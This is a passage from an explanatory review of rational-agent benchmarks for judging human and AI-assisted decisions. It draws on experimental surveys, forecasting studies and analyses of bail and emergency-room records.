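
This division is finer than Wu and colleagues' split into belief loss and optimization loss, in which optimization loss can include both wrong priors and faulty updating.

These losses are easier to define than to measure. A person would turn down a flight with a warning if they overestimated how common delays are, updated badly or acted against their own beliefs. Each mistake would lose them the same 10 cents on average, so a researcher couldn't tell from the score which one they had made. The researcher would have to ask what they believed before and after the warning. Even then, people may have misunderstood the instructions, which could produce any of the four losses. Hullman and colleagues leave it to future work to find a reliable way to estimate each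 loss.

### How many studies pass the test

Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 studies, which they picked at random from an earlier review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Most of the studies dated from 2018 to 2021. Seven concerned matters without a right answer, such as whether people thought a system was fair. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

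| Did participants have enough information to find the best answer? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Only in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| Unclear from the published paper | 4 |

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the source of the LSAT experiment, was among the seven. Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews gave participants enough information only in some conditions.

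Researchers also often scored answers by a different rule from the one that set participants' pay. Only seven of the 39 studies used the same rule for both, and 14 paid everyone a fixed amount. Using two rules can make sensible answers look biased. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 30% chance, and their pay falls with the absolute error. They do best to answer 0%. If the researcher then applies the quadratic rule, this answer scores 0.09 lower than an honest answer of 30% and looks like overconfidence.

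According to the study-by-study results, only four studies gave participants enough information in every condition and used one rule throughout. The correct count may be three, because one of the four is listed as paying a fixed amount, which Hullman and colleagues say makes it impossible to judge answers by the rule used for pay.

The counts involve some judgement. The two coders divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so most studies had only one reader. In a blog post about the first draft, Jessica Hullman reported that six of 35 studies gave enough information. The team had excluded 11 of the 46 studies in that draft and excluded seven in the later version, but the share was similarly low in both (17% and 18%). The survey covers an early period of this research, so it may not describe current practice.

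A study that fails the test can still be useful. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, they can measure how much the AI changes accuracy, but they can't conclude that the people without it reasoned badly. Likewise, the headroom in the LSAT or hotel review experiments shows how much people could gain if they learned what the agent knows. It doesn't show whether they should already have known it.

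### Whether the information is worth the effort

Participants also need a reason to use the information. The rational agent reads every display without effort, but people need time and attention to do so. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated how much more a rational agent would earn by looking at the display than by ignoring it.

In the salting problem, they assume that participants receive $1 per decision, minus one cent for each point lost. An agent who never looks at the forecast earns 92.0 cents on average, and one who uses it perfectly earns 94.3 cents, or 2.5% more. At a wage of $15 an hour, the extra 2.3 cents pays for less than six seconds of work, so a participant who needs longer to read the forecast could reasonably ignore it.

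| Experiment | Pay without looking | Pay with perfect use | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salting, one decision | $0.920 | $0.943 | 2.5% |
| Bus, brunch scenario | $1.983 | $2.046 | 3.1% |
| Bus, festival scenario | $3.776 | $4.054 | 7.4% |
| Bus, museum scenario | $2.440 | $2.484 | 1.8% |
| Fantasy sports | $1.66 | $2.17 | 30.7% |

In the bus study's museum scenario, a participant who read the displays perfectly for all 40 decisions would earn about four cents more in total than one who chose the same sensible departure time throughout. Wu and colleagues conclude that the study's incentives were badly designed for getting people to look at the displays, but that those in the fantasy sports experiment seem reasonable.

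They suggest subtracting an amount that almost everyone would earn anyway, so that more of the pay depends on using the display. In the salting problem, for example, researchers could pay only for points above the average of −9.20 that people get by salting every night. Over many nights, using the forecast would then raise an agent's pay by about 180%, without researchers paying more per point.

Some researchers doubt that pay affects how well participants do. Hullman and colleagues reply that pay can't be expected to have much effect in experiments where the information is worth so little. A small incentive makes a low score weaker evidence that participants couldn't understand the display, but it doesn't prove that they ignored it, since they may try hard for other reasons.

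### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Even a researcher who wants to tell participants everything may not be able to. A scientist who asks a new language model to predict the results of experiments has no record of its accuracy on those experiments. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies what a rational person could do in this position.

In the basic model, a person and an AI each forecast an unknown quantity θ, such as the effect of a treatment. The person's forecast is φ_H and the AI's is φ_AI. The quantity and both forecasts are normally distributed around zero, and the person wants the smallest squared error. The person's forecast is scaled correctly, meaning that without the AI they could do no better than to submit φ_H.

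The person doesn't know the joint distribution, but has an uncertainty set of every joint distribution they consider possible. These distributions differ only in the covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, which measures how closely the two move together. Byun and Wilder treat everything else as known because it is easy to find out. The scientist can ask the model for thousands of forecasts and compare them with their own, but has to run the experiments to check the model's forecasts against the truth.

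The question is whether the person can use the AI in a way that lowers their expected error under every distribution in the set. Suppose they add b times the AI's forecast to their own. Their expected squared error changes by

b² Var(φ_AI) − 2b Cov(θ − φ_H, φ_AI).

The first term is the cost of bringing in a noisy forecast. The second is the benefit, which depends on whether the AI's forecast tends to be high when the person's is too low. Byun and Wilder show that this covariance equals

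Cov(θ, φ_AI) × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H) − Cov(φ_H, φ_AI | θ).

The ratio of variances is the share of variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. The last term is the covariance of the person's and the AI's errors. Shared errors reduce the benefit because the AI can't correct mistakes it also makes.

Now let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the highest covariance of the errors. Some positive weight on the AI is guaranteed to help if and only if

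γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H).

For example, if δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, the error covariance must be below 0.2. The table shows the largest reduction in squared error that the person can then guarantee when θ and the AI's forecast each have a variance of 1. The person's expected error without the AI is 0.5.

| Highest possible error covariance | Guaranteed reduction in error | As a share of the person's error |
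|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.2 or more | None | None |

Negative covariance helps because the two parties then tend to err in opposite directions. Byun and Wilder prove similar results for other distributions and for yes-or-no decisions about investing in a project.

Their proof also implies a simpler form of the condition, that δ must be larger than Cov(φ_H, φ_AI). This means the scientist must be sure that the AI's forecasts covary more with the truth than with the scientist's own forecasts. An AI that agrees closely with the scientist therefore has to meet a higher standard before the scientist can safely use it. The scientist can measure how much the two sets of forecasts covary without running any experiments.

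None of this would limit an agent that knew the joint distribution. It could benefit from any AI forecast that contains new information, even one whose errors closely resemble the person's, because it would know exactly how much weight to give the forecast. If a researcher calculates R after the outcomes are known, the headroom may include gains that nobody could have been sure of making at the time.

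#### Whether to insist on a guarantee

A person who accepts some risk can use the AI more often than one who requires a guarantee. Suppose the covariance between the AI's forecast and the person's is 0.5, and the person thinks the AI's covariance with the truth is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The condition for a guarantee fails because 0.4 is less than 0.5. If the person gives the AI a weight of 0.1 anyway, their squared error rises by 0.03 if the AI's covariance with the truth is 0.4 and falls by 0.05 if it is 0.8, for an average fall of 0.01.

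An agent that maximizes its expected score would take this gamble. Someone who must not do worse than before, such as a doctor trying out a new system on patients, might refuse it. Refusing lowers expected accuracy, but it is a considered choice about risk, so the doctor hasn't necessarily reasoned badly even if a benchmark counts the lost accuracy as headroom.

#### How similar the errors are in practice

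Byun and Wilder measured error correlations on two sets of human forecasts. One was ForecastBench, with 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 questions from prediction markets and data series. The other covered the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They used GPT-5 on ForecastBench and GPT-5-mini on the surveys. OpenAI has since released better models than both.

They also tried prompts that might make the AI's errors less like people's. In some they told it to predict and correct human errors, in others to reason differently from people or from its own first attempt, and in one to ignore background information. In the contrarian prompt, they asked for an "unreasonable" forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The table compares this prompt with an ordinary one. The last two columns give the squared error of the people's forecasts after rescaling to fit the outcomes,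 first alone and then in a cautious combination with the AI's.

| Forecasts and prompt | Correlation of errors | AI's squared error | People's squared error | People and AI combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Surveys, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Surveys, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

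Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the surveys made the correlation negative. It made the AI's own forecasts less accurate but more useful, lowering people's error by 6% instead of 3%. On ForecastBench, one prompt that told the AI to correct human errors instead raised the correlation to 0.995.

The ForecastBench figures are hard to trust. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give a squared error of 0.25, yet the AI's error was 0.451 and the experts' was 0.514 before rescaling. The AI's error more than halved when it gave deliberately unreasonable answers, which suggests a fault in the data or the scoring. The correlation may also be partly due to luck. If error means the outcome minus the forecast, two people who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors, though neither made a mistake. The survey results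 don't show the same signs of faulty data or scoring, and their correlation is much weaker.

A person who has learned from records on one topic how far to trust an AI may misjudge how far to trust it on another. Byun and Wilder learned how to weight human and AI forecasts using all but one topic, then tested the weights on the remaining topic. For surveys about attitudes to immigration, the squared error was about six times as high as with weights learned on that topic. For some other topics, the source of the weights made no difference, and for ForecastBench questions about prices, the weights from other topics worked better.

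### Why honest confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no fixed rule for combining a person's forecasts with an AI's is safe, even if both are calibrated. Having each state how sure they are is a natural solution, but it therefore doesn't remove the need for further data.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, with accuracy measured as the percentage of right answers. It covers every rule that turns the two parties' stated probabilities into an answer, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. If a rule never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the joint distribution, it must always follow the same party. The main exception is when the other party is completely certain. A calibrated forecaster who says 0% or 100% is always right, so following them is safe.

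Their proof gives a recipe for making any other rule fail. Here is the result for averaging, with 12 cases.

| Cases | Right answer | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 7 | Yes | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. The person says 70% in ten cases, of which seven are "yes", and the AI says 40% in five cases, of which two are "yes". In 12 more cases, the person and the AI swap roles. The average is above 50% in all 24 cases, so the rule always answers "yes" and is right 18 times. The person or the AI alone would be right 19 times. Following the person unless the AI is certain would give 21 right answers.

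A rational agent would get all 24 right, because it would know that the answer is "no" whenever one party says 70% and the other 40%. Neither party could work this out from their own record, however well calibrated they were, because it depends on both forecasts together. Calibration alone is enough to get 21 right, by following the AI when it is certain, but the other three require knowledge of the joint distribution.

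The theorem describes the worst case, and real forecasts may be much easier to combine. For example, if the two parties' errors are independent, simple rules for combining their forecasts can work well, though Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally ensure this independence for a person and an AI. The scoring rule also matters. Under squared error, the average of two probabilities never scores worse than the less accurate of the two.

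To approach the benchmark, people need joint records alongside confidence ratings, showing how often the AI was right when it and the person disagreed. Researchers need the same records to calculate R, so a hospital that can estimate its physicians' headroom already has data that could help reduce it.

### Objections to the standard itself

Even with full information, people don't reason like the rational agent. Radiologists treated overlapping evidence as independent, and Agarwal and colleagues found that fact-checkers overestimated their own information. Hullman has met resistance to these benchmarks and suspects that some of it comes from distrust of anything that claims to be "rational".

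Wu and colleagues reply that the benchmark measures the quality of a decision, whatever method the person used, and is not a theory of how people decide. If a doctor relies on rules of thumb and scores close to R, the benchmark will show that the doctor has little to gain from learning Bayes' rule.

This answers the objection for measurement, but only partly for practice. The benchmark measures how much better than people an ideal reasoner would do, but people may not be able to improve that much. Wu and colleagues accept that if people's reasoning bears no relation to Bayes' rule, design changes meant to bring people closer to it may fail. Only an experiment can show whether people can achieve a given improvement.

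Another objection is to expected utility theory, which philosophers and economists have disputed for decades. The theory holds that a rational person picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. Hullman and colleagues reply that a researcher who rejects the theory needs to defend another standard just as rigorously, and that the alternatives rarely have such a firm mathematical basis. Without any standard, the researcher has no grounds for calling a decision bad.

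How much the dispute matters depends on the setting. In the salting problem, a cautious person might salt when the spread is 3 degrees to avoid the small chance of losing 100 points. At one cent a point, that loss is only a dollar, so caution hardly justifies salting. Risk aversion is more reasonable when the stakes are large. Expected utility theory allows for it if the payoffs reflect how much each outcome matters to the person, but a researcher who scores in points or percentage correct leaves it out. People who want a guarantee when the AI's quality is unknown are harder to accommodate, because they refuse to average over the possibilities at all.

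Critics also worry that fixed payoffs lead participants to pursue what the researcher counts as a good decision and set aside other things they care about. Hullman and colleagues answer that vague payoffs don't reveal what else participants care about either, because the researcher can't tell whether a choice reflects those values or confusion about the task. They recommend studying values directly. A researcher could find out what matters to people who make the decision in real life, then build that into the payoffs of a later experiment.

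Some values are hard to build into a scoring rule. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that a person and an AI can be more accurate together while making more errors about some groups of people, or while weakening accountability and patients' trust. A scoring rule can penalize some errors more than others, and it can deduct points for the physician's time. But it scores each case separately, and equal error rates across groups depend on all the decisions together. A hospital that wants equal error rates would have to restrict which decision policies the rational agent may use, which could lower R. Without that restriction, some of its physicians' headroom might be gains that the hospital would not accept.

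## Benchmarks from court and hospital records

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer to every case, controls what participants see and sets the payoffs. Researchers studying real judges and doctors have none of these advantages, but court and hospital records cover hundreds of thousands of decisions with real consequences. Studies have used these records to compare judges and doctors with the best policy that researchers could build from the same data. Guo and colleagues see their benchmark as part of this line of work, which also evaluates decisions by the information available when they were made.

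Much of the research concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or be released. The judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit a new crime. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, over 60% of Americans live in places where judges receive a statistical risk score to help them decide.

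### Three obstacles

If a judge releases a defendant, court records show whether he comes back to court, but if she jails him, nobody learns what he would have done. This is called the selective labels problem, and it makes it hard to measure how much a better policy would improve on the judge's decisions, because that policy would release some of the people she jailed.

Judges and doctors also notice things that the file omits. For example, a judge may see that a defendant seems confused or that his family has come to court. Researchers can use a person's first answer in an experiment, or the judge's final decision in court records, as a proxy for this knowledge. But they can't work out how much risk a decision to jail someone indicates, because the records have no outcomes for people who were jailed.

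Finally, the researcher doesn't know what the judge was trying to achieve. The judge may be more lenient towards young defendants, or care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. If the researcher scores only missed court dates, a judge who successfully pursues another goal will appear to have headroom.

### How missing outcomes turn a benchmark into a range

Suppose a judge hears 200 cases and jails 60 of the defendants. A predictive model has sorted the cases into two risk groups of 100 each.

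| Risk group | Jailed | Released | Released and failed to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| Higher | 40 | 60 | 24 |

The score is the number of released defendants who fail to appear, and lower is better. The rational agent also has to jail 60 people, so it can't lower its score just by jailing more. It sees each defendant's risk group and the judge's decision.

The judge's score is 32 failures. The agent's score depends on how many of the 60 jailed defendants would have failed to appear. If none of them would have, the agent would release them all and jail the 60 higher-risk defendants whom the judge released. That would leave eight failures, so her headroom would be 24. If all 60 would have failed to appear, she jailed the right people and has no headroom. The records are consistent with either extreme.

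To get a single number for headroom, the researcher could assume that jailed defendants would have failed to appear at the same rate as released defendants in the same risk group. This assumes that the judge noticed nothing useful in the courtroom. Two of the 20 jailed lower-risk defendants and 16 of the 40 jailed higher-risk ones would then have failed to appear. The agent would release the whole lower-risk group and jail 60 people from the higher-risk group, leaving 26 failures and headroom of 6.

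More lenient judges can provide some of the missing information. In many courts, cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so different judges see similar mixes of defendants. Suppose a lenient colleague hears 200 equivalent cases. She releases 95 of the lower-risk defendants, and 10 of them fail to appear. She also releases 90 of the higher-risk defendants, and 38 of them fail to appear.

Between 10 and 15 of every 100 lower-risk defendants would therefore fail to appear if released, depending on how many of the five the more lenient judge jailed would have failed to appear. Eight of those the stricter judge released failed to appear, so between 2 and 7 of the 20 she jailed would have done so too. By the same calculation, between 14 and 24 of the 40 higher-risk defendants she jailed would have failed to appear.

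| Assumption about the jailed defendants | Headroom (failures per 200 cases) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 24 |
| The two judges' cases are equivalent | 1 to 8 |
| They are like released defendants in the same risk group | 6 |

The lenient judge's outcomes show that the headroom is above zero, without any assumptions about what either judge noticed. Sampling error makes the real ranges wider.

### Jailing the same number of people, but different ones

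Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used bail records from New York City. Between November 2008 and November 2013, judges there made 758,027 decisions about whether to release a defendant before trial. The researchers trained a model of many small decision trees to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

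One of their comparisons avoids missing outcomes. They start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, and simulate jailing more of them in order of predicted risk until the jailing rate matches that of a stricter judge. In the example above, the lenient judge released 185 people, of whom 48 failed to appear. Jailing another 45, half of the higher-risk defendants she released, would prevent 19 of those failures on average. That would leave 60 people in jail and 29 failures. The stricter judge jailed the same number but had three more failures. The researchers know what happened to everyone this policy releases, because the lenient judge released them too.

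In their best-known simulation, the model ranks all defendants by risk, including those whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate the jailed defendants' outcomes from those of similar defendants whom judges had released. At the judges' own jailing rate, the model's policy would reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Judges had released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

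If the filled-in outcomes are right, these figures understate the headroom, because the policy uses only the file, while a rational agent could also learn from the judges' decisions. It is less clear whether the gap shows poor prediction. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) points out that comparing the pooled decisions of all judges with one model can reveal mistakes only if the judges have the same preferences and the same kind of private information, and if their preferences don't depend on the defendant's characteristics. The paper develops a way to analyse each judge separately.

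### When the missing outcomes come to light later

Hospital records are similarly incomplete. An emergency doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test or an examination of the arteries to check for a blockage, but if she sends the patient home untested, there is no result. Later records still provide some evidence about untested patients, because an undetected heart problem may bring them back to hospital, whereas bail records contain nothing comparable for jailed defendants.

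Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model on emergency-room records to predict which patients' tests would find a problem. They found that doctors mistakenly tested many patients whom the model rated low risk, and these tests rarely led to useful treatment. Doctors also mistakenly left many high-risk patients untested, and some of those patients later had heart attacks or died.

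These later outcomes help rule out the explanation that doctors were acting on useful information missing from the file. If they had tested low-risk patients because of worrying signs, the tests should have found more disease. If they had skipped high-risk patients because of reassuring signs, fewer of those patients should have come to harm. Financial incentives don't easily explain the pattern either. A doctor who earns money from each test might test too many people, and one under pressure to save money might test too few, but neither incentive explains doing both.

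A later heart attack doesn't prove that a test would have helped, since the patient may have been too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared hospital shifts. Staff test more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients don't choose when to arrive based on testing rates. High-risk patients who arrived during high-testing shifts had better outcomes, while low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra tests.

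This study provides stronger evidence of headroom than the bail simulation because it doesn't rely only on filling in missing outcomes. Its conclusion still depends on what doctors are trying to achieve. Rambachan notes that researchers in this field usually assume testing has the same payoffs for every patient, so that a patient's characteristics affect only the doctor's beliefs about disease.

### Choices that no preferences can explain

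Rambachan checks whether any goal could justify a judge's decisions, rather than assuming a goal and measuring how far the judge falls short of it. If no goal could justify them, even allowing for the judge's private information, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

The search needs limits, because otherwise it would always succeed. If every characteristic of a defendant could affect the judge's preferences, those preferences could explain any pattern of decisions. If the missing outcomes could take any value, she might have known exactly who would flee. The researcher has to name the characteristics that may affect her preferences, such as race and age, and assume that everything else on file affects only her predictions. The researcher also has to limit the values the missing outcomes could take, for example by using the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges.

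The test then compares defendants who share the characteristics that may affect preferences. Write x₀ for those characteristics and x₁ for the rest of the file. The judge passes if, for every x₀,

highest failure rate among released defendants at any x₁ ≤ lowest upper limit on the failure rate among jailed defendants at any x₁.

Suppose all 200 defendants in the example have the same race and age. Of the higher-risk defendants whom the stricter judge released, 40% failed to appear. Of the lower-risk defendants she jailed, at most 7 out of 20, or 35%, would have failed to appear. She fails the test because 40% is more than 35%.

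A judge with accurate beliefs would jail people whose risk is above some threshold. Everyone she releases would be at or below that threshold, so it must be at least their average risk, 40%. Everyone she jails would be at or above it, so it can't be more than their average risk, 35%. No threshold meets both conditions. Private information about individual defendants can't resolve the contradiction, because these averages resulted from decisions she made with whatever she knew.

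The violation also implies that her headroom is at least 1, the minimum shown in the table of ranges. If she had released the 20 jailed lower-risk defendants and jailed a random 20 of the released higher-risk ones, she would have prevented eight failures and caused at most seven.

#### Results for New York judges

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases in the same New York records, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. They divided defendants into ten groups by predicted risk and put bounds on the missing outcomes by comparing each judge with the most lenient fifth of judges.

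| Characteristics that may affect preferences | Judges who fail the test | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The usual summary is that at least 20% of these judges, or five of the 25, make systematic prediction mistakes. The other judges may also make mistakes that the test can't detect. When the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, 64% of the judges failed the test.

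The share of judges who fail rises in the last row, though it should fall, because allowing for more kinds of preferences makes decisions easier to justify. The rise may be due to sampling error or to the new prediction models and risk groups that the researchers built for different sets of characteristics. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the conclusion that some judges fail under every version.

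The largest violations all involved the two lowest-risk or the two highest-risk tenths of defendants. Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, the judges underreacted to risk, treating predictably safe and predictably risky defendants too much alike. When the researchers tested only the six middle tenths, every judge passed.

Rambachan and Ludwig also estimated the losses from the mistakes. When race and age could affect preferences, avoiding the mistakes would have been equivalent to lowering the percentage of released defendants who miss court by about 10 points, for the median judge among those who failed before the correction. This is close to a measure of headroom for individual judges, but it covers only the judges who failed.

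#### Why replacing the judge may not help

A judge can make systematic mistakes and still have information that a model lacks. Rambachan simulated two ways of using an algorithm with the judges who failed the test for systematic mistakes. The score was a weighted average of the detention rate and the rate at which released defendants missed court, taken at the worst end of its confidence interval.

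Letting the algorithm decide only the cases with the highest or lowest predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, never made this score worse and improved it by up to 20%. The score sometimes also improved if the algorithm decided every case, but for some weights it got up to 25% worse. One plausible reason is that, in the middle cases, judges use information from the courtroom that full automation would ignore.

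These findings predate 2019, when New York substantially changed its bail law, so they may not describe its judges today. They also depend on which characteristics the test allows to affect a judge's preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which are missing from the records. If a judge is reluctant to jail people with certain family circumstances, and those people are also more likely to miss court, she could fail the test without making any prediction mistakes.

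### Judges who override a risk score

The New York studies compare judges with a model the judges never saw. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and often override the recommendation.

They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the algorithm releases the 75% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the recommendation only because she prefers to release more people then gets the same result as the algorithm. Any difference comes from which people she releases. The law also limits the problem of unknown goals, because it allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

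The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimated them by projecting a trend across judges. Suppose that among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if the algorithm released them all. Cases go to judges almost at random, so differences between judges' defendants shouldn't distort the line, but the trend could bend beyond the range of the data. The researchers found similar results with other ways of extending the line and with a version that projects only as far as the most lenient judge and places limits on the rest.

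On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

A rational agent could always follow the algorithm, so a judge's headroom is at least as large as the algorithm's lead over her. If the projections are right, the judges' average headroom is at least 2.4 points. The figure could be much higher, because an ideal judge would combine the score with what she learned in court. The most skilled judges show that this is possible, but the comparison doesn't show how much further they could improve.

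#### Useful knowledge and noise

Both groups of judges used the information on file in much the same way, and they overrode the score at similar rates and for similar defendants. To test whether they used private information differently, Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the information on file. This gave them an imitation of each group without any private information. The skilled judges did better than their imitation, so they were probably learning something useful in court. The less skilled judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that their departures from their usual pattern were mostly noise.

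Some of this noise had an identifiable cause. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to jail other defendants with low risk scores. The change did not detectably affect the misconduct rate among those they released.

In a survey, the less skilled judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant factors that the algorithm lacks. The survey shows only that these answers correlate with skill, so someone would still have to test whether the teaching works.

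### Randomizing who sees the advice

None of these comparisons shows what judges would have done without the score. Jail populations have fallen in some places that adopted scores, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that it is hard to separate the scores' effect from that of wider reforms in prosecution.

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases. The assessment uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to rate the risks of failing to appear in court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature, with no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891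 hearings.

They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone on a signature who then misbehaves, or demands cash from someone who would have behaved. Nobody can observe the second kind of error. But the researchers show that they can still measure the difference in errors between the two groups, because random assignment makes the groups' defendants equivalent.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and N of them would behave if released on a signature. N is unknown but the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without the score, judges release 750 people, of whom 150 misbehave and 600 behave. They wrongly demand cash from the other N − 600 people who would have behaved, so they make 150 + N − 600 = N − 450 errors. With the score, judges release 700, of whom 120 misbehave and 580 behave, so they make N − 460 errors. Judges make ten fewer errors with the score, whatever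 N is. N also cancels if one kind of error counts for more than the other.

This requires the score to affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant his score was high and this changed his behaviour, N would no longer be the same in both groups.

In the real trial, judges who saw the score agreed with its recommendation in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% for judges who did not see it. But seeing the score didn't change their error rate. This null result doesn't settle whether judges could have made better decisions with the score. It may have added nothing to what they already knew, or it may have contained useful information that they didn't use well.

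#### Limits on how well the score would do alone

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the score alone, so the score's performance can only be estimated as a range. The range can still be informative, because outcomes are missing only for some of the cases where the judge and the score disagreed. The table shows the 943 hearings in which the judge did not see the score.

| | Score recommends signature | Score recommends cash bail |
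|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses signature | 510 | 195 |
| Judge chooses cash bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the score agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements affect which makes more errors. In 195 cases the score recommended cash bail but the judge required only a signature, so the records show whether the defendant misbehaved after release. The comparison is uncertain only because of the 89 cases where the judge required cash bail and the score recommended a signature. Even if the score was right in all 89, it would still make more errors than the judge if fewer than 53 of the 195 released defendants misbehaved, ignoring sampling error.

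Ben-Michael and colleagues found that using the score alone would have been significantly worse at predicting failures to appear and new violent crime than judges were, whether or not they saw the score. Following it would also have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have behaved. A large language model deciding alone would have done worse than the judges too, though the model tested dates from 2024 or earlier.

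This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm beat 90% of the judges. One difference is that they matched the algorithm to each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood. Those recommendations were stricter than the judges: in the table above, the score recommends cash bail for 36% of defendants, and judges required it for 25%. When most people would behave if released, a stricter rule makes more errors even if it ranks people by risk equally well. The Dane County result is therefore evidence against following those recommendations, but weaker evidence that the judges were better at ranking defendants by risk.

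In the trial, some defendants who pay cash bail go free, and some who receive a signature bond stay in jail because of another case or an immigration hold. Those who stay in jail have little chance to commit a new crime outside, so a decision to release them may look better than it was.

A newer study, *Triage Score* (2026), uses a randomized trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone. It also uses generative AI to extract information from the written statements that justify each arrest. This information supplies some of what the numerical records omit, but not what the judge sees in the courtroom.

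### Testing whether experts know something the model doesn't

Before replacing doctors with a model, a hospital should find out whether the doctors use any information that the model lacks. Comparing the accuracy of the doctors and the model doesn't show this, because a doctor may notice something important that the model misses but weigh the rest of the evidence so badly that the model is still more accurate.

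Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test based on swapping decisions between similar patients. The starting assumption is that once the recorded features are known, the doctor's decision says nothing more about the outcome. With X for the features, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's decision or prediction, this is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The test has four steps:

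1. Pair up patients whose recorded features are identical or nearly so.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctor's two decisions.
3. Calculate the total error with the swapped decisions, and repeat the process many times.
4. Count how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the doctor uses only the recorded features, swapping her decisions for the two patients makes no difference on average, because neither she nor the model can tell them apart. If her real decisions beat nearly all the swapped versions, she must have known something that the recorded features don't include.

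For decisions to admit or discharge, the only pairs that matter are those in which the doctor admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of them needed to be in hospital. Suppose there are ten such pairs and she admitted the right patient in nine. If she had chosen by coin toss, she would have done at least this well about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024). Her result would therefore be strong evidence that she had extra information, even if her overall error rate were higher than the model's.

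Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, using records from a large academic hospital system. Doctors there decide whether to admit or discharge each patient, and a standard risk score based on nine inputs can help identify those who are safe to send home. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information the score did not use.

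In the rational-agent benchmark's terms, the doctors' decisions have complementary information value over the score's inputs, at least for some payoffs. The test doesn't measure how large that value is, and it might be zero for the decision the hospital cares about if the information never changes the best action. The result is a reason to look for a way to combine the doctors' decisions with the score, but the gain from doing so would need a separate estimate.

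The pairs also have to be close matches. If the records show that one patient in a pair is sicker, a doctor can choose correctly without any private information, and the test may wrongly suggest that she has it. More pairs make it easier to detect real expertise, but the additional pairs tend to be worse matches.

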